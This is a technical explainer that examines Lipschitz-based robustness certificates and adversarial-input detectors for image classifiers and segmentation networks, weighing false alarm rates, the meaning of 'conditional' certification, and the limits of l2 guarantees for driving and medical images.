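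The logit margin is therefore most useful for deciding which images need closer examination. For example, an evaluator can run compute-intensive attacks or formal verification only on images with small margins. An operator using the margin this way should first measure the correlation for the model being evaluated.

### Detecting adversarial inputs with a known Lipschitz constant

Zhang and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on pretrained classifiers, use margins to reject inputs that may already be adversarial. If the Lipschitz constant is proved, a detector that rejects every input with a certified radius of $\epsilon$ or less will catch every attack that moves an image by at most $\epsilon$ and changes its prediction. This is because the original image is within $\epsilon$ of the altered one and has a different prediction, so the altered image's certified radius can't be larger than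 $\epsilon$.

The detector also rejects any unaltered image whose certified radius is that small. For SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.5% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1. The paper reports higher rates, such as 22% at 0.1, for a detector based on SortNet's own certified radii. But the paper's formulas give both detectors the same test, so the difference must come from how the experiments computed the margins or radii.

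### Replacing the constant with a local estimate

Most pretrained classifiers have no useful proved constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each input. Their simpler detector takes an input $z$ with predicted class $i$ and runs its own attack on it, with up to ten steps and the same budget $\epsilon$. Let $z'$ be the resulting point. With $q$ for the lead of class $i$ over its strongest competitor, the estimated constant is

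$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}$$

The detector rejects the input if

$$q(z) + q(z') \leq \sqrt{2}\,L'\epsilon$$

Substituting the estimate into the right-hand side gives $q(z) - q(z')$, so the condition reduces to $q(z') \leq 0$. The Lipschitz constant cancels, and the detector rejects an input exactly when its own attack makes another class tie with or outscore the predicted class. It works so well on adversarial examples because the original image is a nearby point with a different prediction. It also rejects unaltered images whose predictions an attack can easily change.

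A second detector also moves the input to a nearby point with a larger margin and includes that point in the test. Given the same $z'$, it rejects every input the simpler detector rejects, and sometimes others.

On a CIFAR-10 VGG16, an older convolutional network, both detectors rejected every successful PGD and iterative FGSM attack. They missed a few successful FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks, at most 1.2% at any budget. Zhang and colleagues count 62–83% of the successful attacks as both rejected and formally certified, although their abstract gives 62–82%. The table shows the simpler detector's results.

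| $\ell_2$ budget | False alarms, VGG16 | "Certified" attacks, VGG16 | False alarms, ImageNet ResNet-50 | "Certified" attacks, ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 63.2% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 76.4% | 9.0% | 20.4% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 83.4% | 24.6% | 42.9% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 82.6% | 34.4% | 38.1% |

At an $\ell_2$ perturbation size of 0.5, the standard for CIFAR-10, the detector rejects almost every ordinary image. Adversarial training helps by moving the images farther from the decision boundary. With an adversarially trained VGG16, the false alarm rate at 0.5 fell to 29.8%, and the detector still caught 98.4% of PGD attacks.

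Even a 9% false alarm rate can be impractical if attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 uploaded images are attacks, the detector would flag about 900 ordinary images too, so only about one in 90 flagged images would be an attack. Zhang and colleagues reply that missing an attack can do more harm than a false alarm, and that a system can send refused inputs to a human reviewer, request another form of identification or bring a car to a safe stop. This is plausible for moderating uploads but much less so for a car that would have to stop for 9% of its camera images.

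The simpler detector also took 190 milliseconds per ImageNet image on a V100 GPU. The paper allows tens of milliseconds for driving and hundreds for moderation, so this speed is adequate only for moderation.

### Whether a local estimate can certify anything

The label "certified" depends on a comparison that no one can make when the system is in use. For the simpler detector, an attack counts as certified if $L'$ is at least

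$$L^* = \frac{q(\hat{x}) + q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\hat{x} - x\|_2}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $q$ measures the lead of each image's predicted class. The experimenters know both images, but the operator of a deployed system sees only $\hat{x}$ and so can't tell whether a particular rejection belongs to the certified share.

The condition also adds no protection, because whenever it holds, the detector's attack changes the prediction, and the detector would have rejected the input for that reason anyway. The attacks counted as certified are therefore a subset of those the detector caught in the experiment. Unlike a certified radius, their share gives no guarantee about the next attack.

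The certified share also varies with the attack. When Zhang and colleagues had the attack maximize the margin for the wrong class, the share on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 31%, but the detectors still caught every successful attack. On ImageNet, this attack both changed the prediction and escaped the simpler detector on up to 2.8% of images.

Running several searches and keeping the largest estimate raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 to between 67.5% and 99.5% under the same attack. But this estimate is still only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

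The paper does distinguish full certification, which uses a known global Lipschitz constant, from "conditional" certification, which uses an estimate, and it reports false alarms alongside both. The word "certification" is justified for the first, but the second is better described as successful detection that meets an additional condition after the fact. A local constant could support a certificate if it were a proved upper bound over a region containing every possible original image. For a network like VGG16, such a bound would probably be so large that the detector would reject nearly everything.

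The tests with pretrained classifiers are still useful evidence that the detectors work against known attacks. But the simpler detector depends entirely on its own ten-step attack, so the hardest test would be to look for altered images from which that attack fails. Maximizing the wrong class's margin makes the detector's attack harder, but it isn't a direct search for such images.

### Certificates for medical and street images

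A robustness certificate for a classifier covers one label per image, but a segmentation network labels every pixel, so a useful certificate has to bound how many labels an attacker can change at once. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* derives such a bound from a known Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

Each correctly labelled pixel has its own certified radius $r$, which the method computes from the pixel's logit margin, and a mislabelled pixel has radius zero. The attacker's total effect on the scores is limited, so changing one pixel's label uses up some of what is available for the others. In $\ell_2$, a set of pixels can all be wrong only if

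$$\sum_{\text{pixels in the set}} r^2 \leq \epsilon^2$$

The program finds the largest such set by sorting the pixels by radius and adding up their squared radii, starting from the smallest. For example, five pixels might have radii of 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2, with a budget of 0.1. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0045, which is within the squared budget of 0.01, but adding the fourth gives 0.0109. At most three pixels can be wrong, so the certified pixel accuracy is 40%. Treating each pixel separately would leave four at risk and certify only 20%.

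On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network had 81.8% certified pixel accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. Certification took about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing reached 83.1% and 84.8% with an ordinary network, but it took about a minute per image and its guarantees had a small chance of being false.

A certified accuracy of 81.8% may still be of little use for driving. Pedestrians usually fill far less than the remaining 18% of a street scene, so the guarantee doesn't rule out mislabelling every pedestrian. The method can address this by certifying a chosen group of pixels or the accuracy for one class.

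The paper's medical example does so for polyps in endoscopy images. It limits the false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels that the network misses. On average, the network is guaranteed to miss at most 61.2% of these pixels at a budget of 0.1, and at most 87.1% at 0.3. These limits include pixels that the network misses without any attack. They are also pessimistic, because they assume that an attacker can produce every change in the scores that the Lipschitz constant allows. Still, a guarantee that the network finds an average of 39% of polyp pixels at the smaller budget is weak support for relying on it, especially since it could miss some polyps completely and still meet that average.

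The same example shows how a mean radius can mislead. By the paper's bound, an attacker needs a mean budget of at least 0.563 across the test images to make the network miss 85% of polyp pixels. But with a budget of 0.3 on every image, the certificate cannot rule out an average miss rate of 87.1%, so the guaranteed budget must be much smaller than the mean on some images.

These accuracy guarantees require correct labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. For new images, the paper offers a stability certificate that counts how many pixels would keep their predicted labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

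### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that no current method certifies correctness at the time of use, because that would require knowing the right answer. Certified accuracy on labelled test images can't show that a particular answer is correct either.

Certified radii are also small compared with many ordinary changes. A Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over three million values, so an $\ell_2$ change of 0.1 spread evenly shifts each by about one seventieth of an intensity step. Rounding a camera's readings to whole intensity steps typically produces an $\ell_2$ change of about 2, twenty times larger. A certificate of radius 0.1 doesn't cover this rounding, although the rounding is unlikely to be harmful because it isn't aimed at the network's weaknesses.

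The same limit applies to patches, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that $\ell_2$ guarantees already cover threats such as stickers on traffic signs. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224-by-224 image changes about 1,500 values, and if it shifts each of them by 0.3, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 11.6. The largest budget Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet was 1, and at that budget the detectors already rejected more than half of ordinary ResNet-50 inputs.

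Rotations usually fall outside the certified radius too, because they change pixel values across the whole picture. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives the example of proving that a picture of a car keeps its label under every rotation within 5 degrees. An $\ell_2$ certificate at a small radius doesn't establish this property, so it needs a separate proof.

Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of road can change the images altogether. ISO/IEC point out that a guarantee around one test image doesn't extend to other images. Lipschitz networks partly overcome this because their Lipschitz constant holds for every input, so the system can compute a new certificate for each image it receives. In fog, the certificate would still be valid but would show only that small changes to the foggy image can't alter the network's answer.

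Certificates are still useful where an attacker can make only small changes to a file's pixel values, because they cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test with known attacks can do. ISO/IEC describe formal methods as a complement to statistical testing. The developer of a system for a car or an endoscope would also have to test it on representative images, in poor conditions and with physical changes such as patches, because the main risks there are probably errors that an $\ell_2$ certificate doesn't address.
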